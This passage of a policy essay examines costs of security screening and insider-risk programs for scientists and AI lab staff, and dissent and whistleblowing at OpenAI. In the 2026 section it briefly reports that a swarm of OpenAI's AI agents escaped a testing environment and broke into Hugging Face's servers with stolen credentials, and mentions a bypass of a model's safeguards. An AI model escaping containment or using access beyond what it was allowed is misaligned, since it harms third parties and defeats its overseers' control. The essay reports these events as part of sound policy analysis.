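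A board could also have the head of security report to its independent members, or apply the same access limits and logging to executives as to staff. It could require a second approval before anyone, including the chief executive, exports the weights or changes what a model is trained to do. That works only if the second person can refuse the chief executive without being fired.

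## What screening has cost staff and research

Much of the burden of screening falls on people who are never rejected. They wait months for access, drop a collaborator who might look suspicious, or put off seeing a doctor. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but most of their studies cover security rules or investigations as a whole, so it is hard to tell how much screening itself contributes.

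### Fewer papers for the money

In 2010 Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues published an analysis of research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. They counted papers, authors and collaborations. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the select agent rules don't cover.

After 2002, more people published on anthrax and Ebola, newcomers entered the field faster, and more organizations worked together, but each paper cost far more. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that researchers published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterward. For Ebola, Graber reports in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that the figure fell from 14 to six. The average cost of an anthrax paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to $333,000, and that of an Ebola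 paper from about $71,000 to $167,000.

The effect on collaboration was mixed. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited work between US and foreign authors, but her team's counts show this only for part of the field. Joint papers with foreign authors became more common in Ebola research but rarer in anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. That decline is odd because rules on possessing the bacteria should affect such work least. Authors also left the field faster than *Klebsiella* researchers left theirs. Some may have found the rules unbearable, while others may have come for the new funding, published once and moved on.

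The increase in bioterrorism funding is the main rival explanation for the rise in cost per paper. The government's budget for bioterrorism research at its infectious disease institute went from $270 million in 2002 to at least $1.5 billion in 2003, according to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research*. No field can turn nearly six times the money into six times the papers within a few years, because new laboratories take time to build and new teams have to learn to work with the organisms. Papers per dollar did not change for *Klebsiella*, according to Moseman's *Study*, so microbiology in general had not become less efficient. But *Klebsiella* researchers presumably faced neither the new rules nor the increase in bioterrorism money, so the comparison can't show which of the two raised the cost.

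Most of the increase that does come from the rules is due to requirements other than screening people. The scientists Casman interviewed complained about paperwork, such as recording the exact volume of a sample each time they moved drops between containers, and about paying for guards, cameras and walls. The closest thing to a measure of screening's burden comes from Lisa Hensley, a virologist at USAMRIID, the Army laboratory where Bruce Ivins worked. When she arrived in 1998, it took her about a month to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory. She told Grant that by 2010, background checks and psychological and medical tests meant a newcomer waited six to nine months to enter the lower-security laboratory where training began. For someone on a three-year research post, that is between a sixth and a quarter of the job. This is one scientist's estimate for one institute, and the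 Army's rules were stricter than the federal ones.

### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. The department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen, many of them over failures to disclose ties to Chinese institutions on grant applications. One was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later, and the department retired the initiative's name in early 2022.

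The campaign investigated people who already had jobs and grants, so it was closer to monitoring than to screening, but it is still useful evidence about what happens when a whole group believes it is under suspicion. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Forty-two percent were afraid to conduct research, and 65 percent worried about collaborating with China. Sixty-one percent had thought about leaving the United States, although 89 percent wanted to contribute to its leadership in science. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent had considered not applying for new ones.

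The survey's most quoted figure, that 72 percent of respondents did not feel safe as researchers, combines 51 percent who felt unsafe with 21 percent who were unsure. Respondents gave reasons beyond government action, with 67 percent citing federal investigations and 65 percent citing anti-Asian hate and violence.

An advocacy group formed in response to Chen's case distributed the questionnaire through its members and through professional associations. Nobody knows how many people received it, and those who felt threatened had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this bias probably exaggerates the harm, but they point to two earlier surveys with similar results. One of them, described in Committee of 100's *Racial Profiling Among Scientists* (2021), also questioned scientists not of Chinese descent and found significant differences between the groups.

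| Survey | Respondents of Chinese descent | Response rate | Fear | Effect on grants | Leaving the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 1,304 | Unknown | 51% felt unsafe | 34% of all respondents had considered avoiding federal grants | 61% had thought about it |
| University of Michigan | 295, from Asian or Chinese faculty groups | 32% | 59% felt unsafe | 28% had considered avoiding federal grants | 32% had thought of moving to Asia, 26% to Canada, Europe, Australia or New Zealand |
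| Committee of 100 and University of Arizona | 1,060 | 6.8%, including other scientists | 51% feared government surveillance | 38% found funding harder to get because of their race or origin | 42% said investigations had affected their plans to stay |

The Michigan survey's organizers invited 927 people, so a rough lower limit can be calculated for how many felt unsafe or considered avoiding federal grants. Even if nobody who ignored the invitation did either, the shares among all those invited would be about 19 percent and 9 percent. The true shares are almost certainly higher, but even these would be worrying in a group that a country wants to keep.

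A survey like this can establish that fear was common among the people it reached, but it is weaker evidence about causes. Xie's team found that people who were afraid to conduct research had about four times the odds of thinking about avoiding grants, after adjustment for field, rank and other attitudes. But general pessimism may have influenced both answers. Many people who think about leaving may also never leave.

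Xie and colleagues used records of where scientists work to count authors with Chinese surnames who began their careers at US institutions and later switched to Chinese ones. The number rose 40 percent, from 1,062 in 2018 to 1,490 in 2021. They interpret this as an acceleration after the initiative began, but the count had risen 49 percent in the three years before it, so percentage growth across all fields combined did not speed up. China was also offering returning scientists money and prestige throughout the period.

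*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of harm. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began asking universities to investigate undisclosed foreign funding. The study compared 35,140 US life scientists who had previously published with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. It compared how each group's output changed after 2018, which cancels out anything that affected both equally.

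The scientists with Chinese collaborators published 2.1 percent fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison, and citations to their papers fell by about 10 percent. The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, and was wider in fields that depended more on NIH money and Chinese partners. Citations may have fallen partly because fewer Chinese colleagues cited the work, rather than because the work got worse.

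By July 2021, the known investigations covered 214 scientists. Even if all of them belonged to the first group, they would make up only 0.6 percent of it, too few to explain the decline on their own. Most of the harm apparently fell on people who had not been accused. In interviews, several scientists told Jia and colleagues that they had become less willing to start projects with partners in China and had lost time moving to other topics.

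### Why people avoid treatment

A program that can take away someone's job over a mental health problem gives that person a reason to hide it. The clearest figures come from soldiers and pilots, whose careers also depend on others judging them fit. *Combat Duty in Iraq and Afghanistan, Mental Health Problems, and Barriers to Care* (Hoge et al., 2004) surveyed US combat troops anonymously. Of those whose answers suggested a mental disorder, at most 40 percent had sought professional help, and half said that seeking help would harm their careers. *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (Hoffman et al., 2022) surveyed 3,765 pilots, and 56 percent said they had avoided health care for fear of losing the medical certificate they need to fly.

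Both groups differ from the staff of a weapons plant or a pathogen laboratory, and soldiers also worried about looking weak. But in 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that applicants for security clearances would no longer have to report counseling for the effects of combat, because the question was discouraging troops from getting help.

People may also fear rules that don't exist, as did the scientists who wrongly thought depression would bar them from working with select agents. The National Research Council suggested clarifying the rule on the application form. It also noted that permanently excluding someone who has recovered from a severe disorder conflicts with much current medical thinking.

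When staff avoid treatment, a program loses the information it most needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people at a laboratory go through a serious depression or a drinking problem in one year, and that 120 of them would normally see a doctor. If fear keeps half of the 120 away, the number without treatment rises from 80 to 140. The laboratory's medical records then contain 60 cases instead of 120, so its staff appear healthier than before. The rule also puts honest people at a disadvantage, since those who report a problem risk suspension while those who conceal one keep working.

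The loss can happen at a later stage, as it did with Ivins, who saw psychiatrists but left them off his annual medical forms. Stricter use of medical records might have caught him, but it might also have deterred him from ever seeing a psychiatrist. An employer can reduce this problem by treating care as a point in someone's favor and removing people only for dangerous conduct or a present inability to do the job. The nuclear programs partly do this by letting people return after treatment.

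### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen, wrote computer codes that simulated nuclear explosions at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In the mid-1990s, US officials came to believe that China had obtained secrets about the W88, an American warhead. Energy Department investigators looked for a leak at Los Alamos and settled on Lee, who had visited China and met weapons scientists there. Yet many other offices and contractors had the same information.

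In December 1998 Lee passed a polygraph test given by an Energy Department contractor. The FBI later disputed the result and said he failed a second test. The department fired him in March 1999, days after the *New York Times* reported the suspected theft, and his name was soon in the news around the world.

Investigators then discovered that Lee had copied restricted weapons codes to an unsecured computer network and to portable tapes. This was a serious breach and a good reason to take away his access. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts, but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about him. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the government dropped the rest. The judge, James Parker, apologized to him from the bench and said that the officials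 responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation". In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks about him.

Like Steven Hatfill, Wen Ho Lee became publicly known as a suspect in a crime that nobody could prove he had committed. The case also hurt his colleagues. Asian American academic groups urged scientists to boycott the national weapons laboratories, and the Energy Department expanded polygraph testing of laboratory staff around the same time.

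The FBI had been investigating Lee for nearly three years before anyone found the tapes. A check on large transfers of restricted files could have exposed the copying much earlier, whoever had done it. The long inquiry into whether he was loyal to China did him great harm and never settled the question.

### Foreign staff at AI labs

The US government briefly imposed a much blunter restriction on an AI lab in June 2026. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers.

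According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order did not arise from suspicion of anyone on the staff. Anthropic had said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to both models resumed the next day.

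For those 18 days, employees' access to their company's best models depended on their nationality, regardless of anything they had done as individuals. No figures on the lost work seem to be public. The episode revived fears of a wider crackdown. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, cited by Just Security.

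A lasting rule of that kind could affect a large part of the field. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. An export rule would affect fewer people than that, because the estimate includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, and US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens. Company figures are not public. China is the largest single source of these researchers. Of those who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38 percent had earned their first degrees there, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

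Individual licenses would make such a rule less restrictive, but each application covers one person, and the lab must keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits for a decision. For technology under the stricter arms-export rules, the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals.

The China Initiative studies suggest that some researchers would leave or stay away without being rejected first. Computer scientists and engineers were among the faculty most likely to consider avoiding federal grants. An AI researcher who feels unwelcome can go elsewhere, including to labs abroad that are recruiting. A nationality rule would risk these losses while giving little protection against ideological insiders, since it would not apply to American citizens such as Ivins and Ana Montes.

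### When the costs are worth paying

Most of these burdens depend on how many people a program covers and how long it takes. If the invented lab of 5,000 people made everyone wait six months for access, as Hensley's newcomers did, the waiting would total 2,500 person-years. If the lab vetted only the 100 people who can copy its best model's weights, and decided each case in a month, the total would be about eight person-years, and most of those people could do other work in the meantime. NSABB wanted a tiered list of select agents, and it wanted the federal check to stay quick enough that laboratories could still recruit, including from abroad.

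Appeals can correct wrong decisions only for people who apply. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 84 percent of the faculty who intended to avoid federal grants feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. A written promise that people could correct honest errors without penalty might therefore persuade more of them to apply than a better appeals board would.

Treating staff fairly during screening may also improve security. The National Research Council reports a concern among personnel experts that screening people find intrusive or unjust could make them resentful and so more open to the misconduct it is meant to prevent. The Council found no clear evidence that this happens.

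Scientists also suffer when screening misses a real insider. NSABB calls the cost of the emergency response, cleanup and investigation after the 2001 letters enormous. If Ivins sent the letters, the Army's failure to stop him is partly responsible for the burdens on anthrax researchers since then, including the hundreds of inquiries into innocent people and many of the rules that Casman's interviewees complained about.

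In February 2009, years after the anthrax attacks, Ivins's institute, USAMRIID, suspended its research on select agents after finding problems in its records of what it held. The Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research* links the suspension to the scrutiny that followed the FBI's accusation against him. A modest check that had kept Ivins away from anthrax would have spared his colleagues much of this disruption. A check that he would have passed would not have helped, and he did pass the federal one introduced after the attacks.

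## Dissent and whistleblowing under insider-risk programs

Suppose an engineer thinks her lab is about to release a model too early. She argues with her manager, tells friends the work has become wrong, and asks a former colleague at an outside safety group what he would do. She has done nothing wrong so far and may be about to become a whistleblower, but a security team looking for ideological insiders would take an interest in her.

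If a lab investigates an employee for lawful criticism, her colleagues may keep their own doubts to themselves for fear that speaking up will count against them. Criticism withheld for this reason is called chilled dissent. A lab can do without some of it, but some may concern a failed safety test or an unlocked door.

### Warning signs that critics share

The FBI's brochure *The Insider Threat*, written for employers, lists motives and behaviors that may point to a spy. The table paraphrases the main ones, and its second column estimates whether an honest whistleblower would show them.

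| Warning sign | Would a whistleblower show it? |
|---|---|
| Anger at the employer, to the point of wanting revenge | Anger often, a wish for revenge less often |
| Disagreements with managers or colleagues | Yes |
| A desire to help an underdog or a cause | Yes |
| Loyalty to another person, company or country | Sometimes, if loyalty to a profession or the public counts |
| Interest in matters outside the person's duties | Often, if the problem is in another team |
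| Copying confidential material or taking it home | Sometimes, to keep as evidence |
| Contact with competitors or other unauthorized people | Often, with a reporter, an official or an outside expert |
| Worry about being under investigation | Often, once she has complained |
| Working odd hours without authorization | No more than anyone else |
| Debt or unexplained wealth | No more than anyone else |
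| Unreported foreign contacts or travel | No |

The brochure cautions that most people with such traits never commit a crime. Unexplained wealth and secret trips abroad would help distinguish a paid spy from a whistleblower, but they are much less useful for identifying an ideological insider, who may be unpaid and have no foreign contacts. The remaining signs are mostly anger, conviction and talking to outsiders, which are also found in whistleblowers.

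Insider-risk programs can better distinguish whistleblowers from malicious insiders by looking at what a person takes and who receives it. An employee who wants to prove that her lab skipped a safety test needs a few emails or test results, not the model weights.

US agencies have struggled with this distinction. After Chelsea Manning's leak, President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up insider-threat programs. A 2012 Defense Department strategy, which the McClatchy newspapers obtained, called leaking "tantamount to aiding the enemies of the United States", although leaking to a reporter and selling secrets to a foreign government may have very different aims. In 2014 Senator Chuck Grassley asked how the FBI's program would avoid catching whistleblowers. By his account, an FBI official answered that whistleblowers would have to register to be protected, a requirement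 that does not help someone still deciding whether to complain.

### The federal loyalty program of 1947

The largest American attempt to screen staff for their beliefs began in March 1947, when President Truman ordered loyalty checks on civilian employees of the executive branch and on applicants. The FBI checked their names against its files. If it found something damaging, it investigated further, and a loyalty board then judged the case. The board could treat "sympathetic association" with an organization on the Attorney General's list as evidence of disloyalty. At first, a board needed reasonable grounds to believe a person was disloyal to rule against them, but from 1951 reasonable doubt about their loyalty was enough.

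By the time President Eisenhower replaced the program in 1953, it had checked about 4.7 million people. Information in their files led to full investigations of roughly 26,000 of them, and the government dismissed or refused to hire about 560, or one in 8,400 of those checked. Several thousand more resigned or withdrew their applications while their cases were open.

The program seems to have found no spies. Seth Richardson, who chaired the board that reviewed appeals, told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that more than three million checks and some 10,000 full investigations had not turned up a single case of espionage. But Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department, was passing information to the Soviet Union until the FBI arrested her in 1949. The FBI had found her through decoded Soviet messages.

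The checks may have frightened spies away, or few spies may have been left by 1947, because Elizabeth Bentley, a Soviet courier, had given the FBI dozens of names in 1945. Some of those who resigned may also have had something to hide. These possibilities can't be tested now, and they would not show that the 560 were dangerous.

Dorothy Bailey, a staff trainer at the US Employment Service, was one of those who lost their jobs. The evidence against her came from informants whose names neither she nor the board knew. At her hearing, a board member asked whether she had written to the Red Cross about its practice of keeping Black and white donors' blood apart. Objecting to racial segregation had become a possible sign of disloyalty. The Supreme Court split evenly on her case in 1951, which left her dismissal in place.

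The psychologists Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook interviewed federal employees for *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (1952). They described people who had become careful about what they read, whom they met and which groups they joined, even where no rule required it.

A much bigger study covered universities, where professors faced state loyalty oaths, congressional committees and nervous trustees. In spring 1955 the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens had interviewers question 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges. *The Academic Mind* (1958) reported that nearly half showed some apprehension about their political opinions and their jobs. Those most willing to tolerate radical colleagues and speakers tended to be the most apprehensive. But only 9 percent said they had toned down something they had written to avoid controversy.

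Far more professors worried than admitted to censoring their writing. Perhaps fear mostly didn't change what they did. Or they may have held back in less obvious ways, in the classroom or over lunch, or disliked admitting to an interviewer that they had given in. The survey also missed dismissed professors who had left teaching.

Even a 9 percent chance that an employee keeps quiet could be serious at a lab, depending on how many people know about a problem. If ten employees know that a test failed and each decides independently whether to speak up, somebody will almost certainly mention it. If only one employee knows, there is a 9 percent chance that nobody else finds out, and specialized safety work is often closer to this case. Ten people may also all keep quiet for the same reason, such as having just watched a colleague lose her job.

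### Non-disparagement and the "right to warn"

The dispute over dissent at AI labs became public in May 2024, when Vox reported on the exit papers OpenAI gave departing employees. They included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred signers from criticizing the company or mentioning the agreement itself. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's handling of safety, refused, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity clause. The company dropped the clause and released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements.

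In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to create an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. Most controversially, they asked companies not to retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for offering few details about what OpenAI had done wrong. The complaint is reasonable, but part of the signers' point was that confidentiality agreements kept them from giving details. A letter published by Senator Schatz's office then pressed OpenAI to describe its non-retaliation policies and say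 to whom its whistleblower channels reported.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal that spring had already involved both security and dissent. He was a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. According to his account, which thezvi summarizes in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and research secrets against espionage, especially by China. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and human resources officially warned him for doing so. Before the company fired him, it questioned him about his views on safety and his team's "loyalty". OpenAI said it dismissed him over a leak, not for raising concerns. He said the document was a set of ideas on safety that he had sent to outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive.

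Both accounts could be partly true. But a question about loyalty does nothing to establish whether a document contained secrets.

### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

A similar but larger dispute broke out in autumn 2026. That July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research, another safety organization, examine internal records of the incident. Their findings came out in late August.

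Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and on keeping AI models monitorable, so that people can still follow what they are doing. Jasmine Wang, a program manager, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). All three had posted publicly in September about safety or slowing down.

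The Wall Street Journal broke the story on October 1, reporting an allegation that the three researchers had shared confidential information with an outside safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said the same day that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It later told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group. In a memo to staff, a research leader praised their work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

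The three replied on October 8 with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They denied leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on September 1 that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

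Each also described the reason OpenAI had given for the dismissal:

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He shared none, removed sensitive details first and kept his managers informed |
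| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake "within minutes" |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before firing them and found that their conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, on the messaging app Signal used disappearing messages, a setting that deletes texts automatically. Someone passing on secrets might use that setting to destroy evidence, but many people in AI use it out of habit because old messages are a security risk. It also deletes any messages that could have cleared the researchers.

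It is still in dispute what information the researchers shared, whether a clear rule forbade sharing it, and whether OpenAI would have fired someone less outspoken for the same conduct. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the rules. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, although Korbak and Balesni say the company gave them reasons of exactly that kind. Privacy or the prospect of a lawsuit may explain some of the silence, but OpenAI could name the rule and the general type of information without revealing a secret.

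The timing fits either account. The people who worked most closely with outside investigators had the most opportunities to share too much, and an embarrassed management also had the most reason to resent them. In the statements reporters have quoted, OpenAI does not accuse any of them of copying model weights.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29 asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offense. They asked for answers by November 13 and a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

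There is little public evidence on how far the firings have silenced others. In July, before the firings, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, which suggests that many staff were willing at the time to criticize their industry under their own names. The dismissed researchers later said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They may be right, but they have an interest in the claim and no longer work with those colleagues. An annual anonymous survey of lab staff would be much better evidence than the open letter or the researchers' account.

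### What California's law covers

The main American protection written for AI staff is in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. Under the law, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, or use a contract to prevent one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

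Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This demanding standard could matter a great deal in a case like the one at OpenAI, where the employer says it had another reason.

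But the law protects few people, and only when they report to certain recipients. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and happens to discover a danger may not qualify, and contractors do not. The law protects disclosures to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate, but not to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

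Korbak would probably count as a covered employee, but what he told METR would not count as a protected report. Balesni might have a better claim to protection for anything he told executives about a serious enough danger. Wang's position would depend on what a program manager on a safety team is responsible for.

Staff whom SB 53 leaves out can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The "right to warn" letter had argued that such laws are too weak for AI because many AI risks don't involve breaking the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed the bill, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026. Extending its whistleblower section to contractors and all technical staff would be an obvious first step.

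### Silence and leaks

Critics inside a lab often know where its security is weak. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had been warning leaders about lax controls since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, elsewhere under strict controls. One source said the company has since moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. Several former employees were not surprised when staff found a hidden recorder in a conference room that autumn.

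Months before the Hugging Face breach, two other employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. An insider-risk program that silenced such employees would hide the dangers it exists to prevent. It would also discourage peer reporting, since few people will report a friend to an office they think punishes opinions.

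The invented lab of 5,000 people, three of whom would misuse their access, shows how much this matters. Suppose colleagues' reports give each of the three a 30 percent chance of being exposed, so the lab catches 0.9 of them on average. The lab then starts investigating everyone who objects to its work on principle. This group of 100 includes one of the three threats and 99 harmless people, and each investigation has a 50 percent chance of exposing a real threat. If fear halves the chance of a useful report from a colleague, the lab now catches 0.88 of the three on average, slightly fewer than before. If fear cuts that chance by only a quarter, the lab catches 1.06. Nobody has measured the real effect, so neither side can use this arithmetic to support its case.

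The opposing argument is that a lab cannot keep secrets unless it can punish leaks. A research method that reaches the wrong hands does the same damage whether the leaker acted from greed or conscience. If a good motive were a complete defense, thieves would claim one, and an employee who expected to be caught could file a safety complaint first for protection.

Sincere people also make mistakes, and one mistaken employee is enough to cause a leak. If each of 1,000 well-meaning employees independently has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly deciding that the public must see some dangerous document, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem. When any member of a group can act alone, the person most convinced that acting is right makes the decision for everyone,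 and that person is often wrong.

This is a strong argument against letting individuals publish secrets at their own discretion. It is a much weaker argument against confidential reports to an official, who can check a mistaken claim before it does harm. It does not justify punishing an employee who reveals nothing secret but says she thinks her company is reckless.

### Remedies, tried on the OpenAI cases

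One remedy is to remove security inquiries from the control of managers the suspect has criticized. Investigators could report to independent directors, who would have to approve the dismissal of anyone who had recently raised a safety concern. OpenAI already has a board committee for safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, explains that under the company's 2025 agreements with two state attorneys general, directors must consider only its mission in safety and security decisions, not stockholders' financial interests. This committee seems well suited to review the 2026 dismissals, but Balesni is said to have coordinated his work with board members, so some of the reviewers might also be witnesses. An outside arbitrator with access to the confidential evidence would avoid that problem.

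A lab cannot leave a suspected thief logged in while its directors review the case. The nuclear programs deal with this by separating suspension from removal. A lab could likewise cut off someone's access within minutes, keep paying them, and decide about the job later. The Defense Department must also give its reasons in writing, whereas Korbak says he got no written reasons.

A protected channel to someone outside the company would help staff who do not trust any internal reviewer. Federal trade secret law already gives people immunity for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A channel for AI would have to go further and accept reports of dangers that are still legal. It could also include approved evaluators bound to secrecy, in which case Korbak and Balesni would have known what they could tell METR.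 It would do little for Wang, whose dispute with OpenAI is about an inbox.

A thief would gain little from a whistleblowing channel that accepted descriptions and documents but never model weights. A foreign intelligence service could still try to recruit one of the evaluators who receive the reports, so the evaluators would need vetting too.

Labs can also write rules that name acts instead of opinions, such as "Do not copy weights without a second person's approval" and "Do not use disappearing messages to discuss unreleased models". If OpenAI had clearly stated the second rule in advance, the Signal chats would have been a simple disciplinary matter. Without such a rule, the company and its critics can each interpret the use of disappearing messages to fit what they already believe. "Do not mishandle sensitive information" also names an act, but so vaguely that a manager can decide afterward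 what it covered.

Even a precise rule can serve as a pretext if the lab enforces it only against people it dislikes. For example, half the staff may still have access to an inbox they no longer need. Whoever reviews a dismissal should ask how many other employees broke the same rule and what happened to them. OpenAI's account of Wang's case becomes much more believable if it fired everyone who opened an executive's email under similar circumstances, and Wang's does if she was the only one of them it fired.
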